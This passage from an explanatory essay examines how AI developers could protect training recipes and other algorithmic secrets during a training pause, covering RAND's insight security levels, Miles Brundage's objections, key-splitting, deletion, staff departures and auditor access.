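Unconfirmed reports said that the stolen material included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Kannegieter stresses in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it's unclear how much training data or how many process secrets the hackers obtained. The alleged asking price was $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day. If the stolen material included much finished training data, the thieves were offering it for a tiny fraction of what it had cost to make. Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a company spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

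If a contractor produced a developer's practice tasks or expert answers, it may have its own copies, and the developer's security doesn't cover those.

### What one compromised account gives away

Each of RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) describes the protection a developer would need against attackers of a particular strength. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and RAND assumes at every level that the developer also protects its weights.

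Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request. One team at an imaginary company has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the saving depends on the training data. The table shows how she gets her answer at each level and what a thief who had taken over her account would get.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What the thief gets |
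|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe | The full recipe, and other teams' secrets too |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
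| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | The other team sends a summary without the techniques, through a monitored channel | Her own team's work and that summary, with a risk of setting off an alarm |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and the company marks her copy | The same, even if the thief controls all of her team's servers |
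| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years and $1 billion | Staff carry the summary by hand between isolated buildings | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

The biggest change comes at ISL2, when the thief no longer gets the recipe itself. This change is also one of the easiest to make, because it depends mostly on managers asking who needs to know what. But a busy manager can easily send the whole document instead of a summary. At ISL3 the company gives each group of secrets a codeword, makes employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each group, and uses software to enforce the boundaries.

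ISL4 adds encryption with different keys for each group, so someone who breaks into Dr Chen's servers can't decrypt the other team's files. If her marked copy appears on the internet, the company can tell it came from her. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

A thief would do better to compromise someone on the team that developed the recipe. The levels make such an attack harder in many ways, but the people who work on the recipe still have to be able to read it. Much of the benefit of dividing up information therefore comes from having fewer people worth attacking. Suppose each person with the full recipe has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, whether through carelessness, bribery or a stolen password. If *n* people have it for *t* years:

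chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>

Suppose each person who knows a recipe has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 39% in one year and 92% over five years. With 20 people, it is 2% and about 10%. The 0.1% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, since a spy who finds a way to reach one employee can try it on the next. But cutting the number of people from 500 to 20 would be worthwhile at almost any plausible leak rate.

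Even the top level, ISL5, doesn't guarantee protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a company at that level "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

### What the protection costs

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and many developers may already meet them. ISL3 is noticeable in daily work. For example, researchers can't use their own devices or removable drives, and the company monitors their behaviour for signs of theft. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

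ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory operates. At ISL4, staff can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, a burdensome rule for developers that now rely on AI for much of their programming. They can work remotely only from approved locations and must report certain relationships. At ISL5, they can't work on insights remotely at all, and some may have to live on site. Everyone with access to the most sensitive insights works on only one group of secrets.

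That last rule is especially hard to follow in AI research. The parts of a recipe interact, so whoever chooses the next experiment has to see several of them at once.

The experts disagreed most about measures like these. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. On restrictions that slow research, both sides largely accepted that strong security was necessary and would be costly, but they differed over whether it was worth the cost to a particular company.

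AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably be too great. He uses "security doomer" for people who believe that AI systems can't be protected from capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their reasoning. Writing shortly after GPT-4.5's release, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its research speed for security, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left, would soon fall behind. He also thinks it's unrealistic to require security clearances for everyone at American frontier companies, because so many of their essential staff aren't citizens. RAND's ISL5 would limit access to certain insights to people with a clearance or an equivalent check.

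Brundage is more optimistic about weights. States have mostly kept nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, and companies routinely protect cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars to a thief. As with weights, few people need direct access to either. To show how much harder weights are to carry off than ideas, he imagines writing down a trillion of them by hand at one per second, which would take about 32,000 years (he says hundreds of thousands). He also argues that governments and companies could share the cost of developing better protection.

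He isn't very worried about leaving most secrets exposed, because they are useful only to someone with the hardware to exploit them, and hardware is relatively easy to control. But he thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a while.

His argument is weaker for a developer that stops before training. It has no weights of the planned model to protect, so it would have to rely on attackers' lack of chips, which is little protection if the dangerous ability comes from post-training that needs few chips. His point about the drawbacks of strict security also depends on competition. A company that stops alone still has to sell its other products against rivals, and strict security could hurt it there. Slower research does much less harm to each developer if they all stop together.

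### Splitting, sealing and deleting

RAND's framework and Brundage's essay both assume a company that is still developing its models, so applying their ideas to a pause is largely inference. But a pause seems to remove the main objection to dividing up a recipe. While developers are preparing a run, many engineers need its settings and someone has to see how all the parts fit together. Once the run is paused, most of them don't need the complete plan.

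The company could give the data mixture, architecture, training code and notes each to a different group. This would help most against a thief who needs the whole recipe. But a good post-training method is valuable by itself, so the company should probably restrict access to parts like that most tightly.

Parts that nobody needs during the pause could be sealed. The company would encrypt them and divide the key so that several people had to cooperate to use it. RAND includes this kind of cryptography at ISL3, though it lists it under software integrity. One method uses a curve:

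*y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*<sup>2</sup>

Here *s* is the key, and *a* and *b* are random numbers. Each of five trustees receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but two points are compatible with every possible key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, which makes this exact. A thief would have to compromise three trustees, and the company could lose two points without losing the recipe. If three of the five trustees worked for outside institutions, the company couldn't reopen the files without the agreement of at least one of them.

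Sealing protects only the copies the company knows about. If researchers have shared a recipe freely for two years, fragments will be in old chats, backups, laptops and contractors' systems. A company that has labelled and tracked its sensitive files from the start, as RAND recommends at ISL3 and above, has a much better chance of finding every copy. A company that starts tracking on the day of the pause may seal the official copy and miss several others.

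Deletion is safer than sealing but harder to reverse. If the experiments behind a recipe cost $1.5 billion, few companies will want to destroy the results when they hope to resume in a year. The best candidates for deletion are probably materials specific to the dangerous ability, such as practice tasks that teach a model to break into computers. The company might never want to use these, while a thief could apply them to another model. RAND suggests keeping methods for potentially dangerous abilities apart from general ones, which would let a company delete the potentially dangerous methods without losing the rest of its work.

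Deleting the logs of trial runs would also make it harder for a thief to check whether a copied recipe works. But the developer might need those logs to understand why the planned model seemed dangerous, and investigators or courts might need them too.

None of this works well for methods the company still uses. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it kept doing smaller ones, and its staff needed the know-how behind them. A company in that position can seal the plans for its next model but has to leave most of its general methods in daily use.

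The length of the pause also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated buildings and vetted staff required for ISL5 can take years to arrange. A company that stops for two weeks can restrict access to files but doesn't have time to build such a facility. A ten-year pause would be long enough, although the recipe might be most exposed in the first few years, before the new protections were ready.

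### The people who remember it

A company can't delete its employees' memories. Employees will forget some exact numbers, but they are likely to remember the main ideas and which approaches failed, which are also the easiest things to pass on.

A pause could make people more likely to leave. Researchers who joined a company to train frontier models may not want to spend years without training one, and a competitor that hasn't paused would be glad to hire them. If 15% of the people who know the recipe leave each year, 56% will have gone after five years. Once they leave, the company can no longer monitor their devices or restrict their travel, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce when the secret can be stated in one sentence. RAND's experts considered former employees a risk that even the weakest attackers could exploit.

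The developer could pay key people to stay, give them work on safety or older models, and, where the law allows, require a gap before they join a competitor. A general pause would also reduce demand for their knowledge, since no other developer could lawfully use it for a larger model. The remaining buyers would be those willing to break the rules, and they might pay more.

### Letting verifiers in without spreading the recipe

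Other companies and governments may not take a developer's word that it has stopped. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting independent auditors examine non-public information about a developer's models, training processes and use of computing power, and interview its staff. Any auditor who learns the recipe could also leak it.

Some checks during a pause wouldn't require access to the recipe. An auditor can check whether a large run is under way by looking at what the company's chips are doing, without seeing the data mixture. To judge whether the planned model would be dangerous, an auditor would need much more information, including the scaling forecasts and probably parts of the recipe. If a treaty allowed medium-sized runs only with approved methods, its inspectors would also need to understand those methods.

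For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also read documents too sensitive to share and summarize them for auditors. Fewer people would then see the recipe, but the system would need access to everything and could reveal secrets in the same way as an internal coding assistant. Auditors who later join a competitor are another risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, mainly to keep auditors independent, but it would also help with secrecy.

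One auditing proposal describes four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Rival states would presumably want the highest level before relying on each other's word in a pause.

Strict secrecy also conflicts with international inspection. At ISL5, RAND would restrict certain insights to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign governments. Foreign inspectors could still check a sealed recipe without reading it. The developer could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Inspectors could recompute the code at each visit to confirm that the files had not changed, and the trustees could confirm that nobody had asked for the key. Neither check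 would show whether someone had kept another copy.
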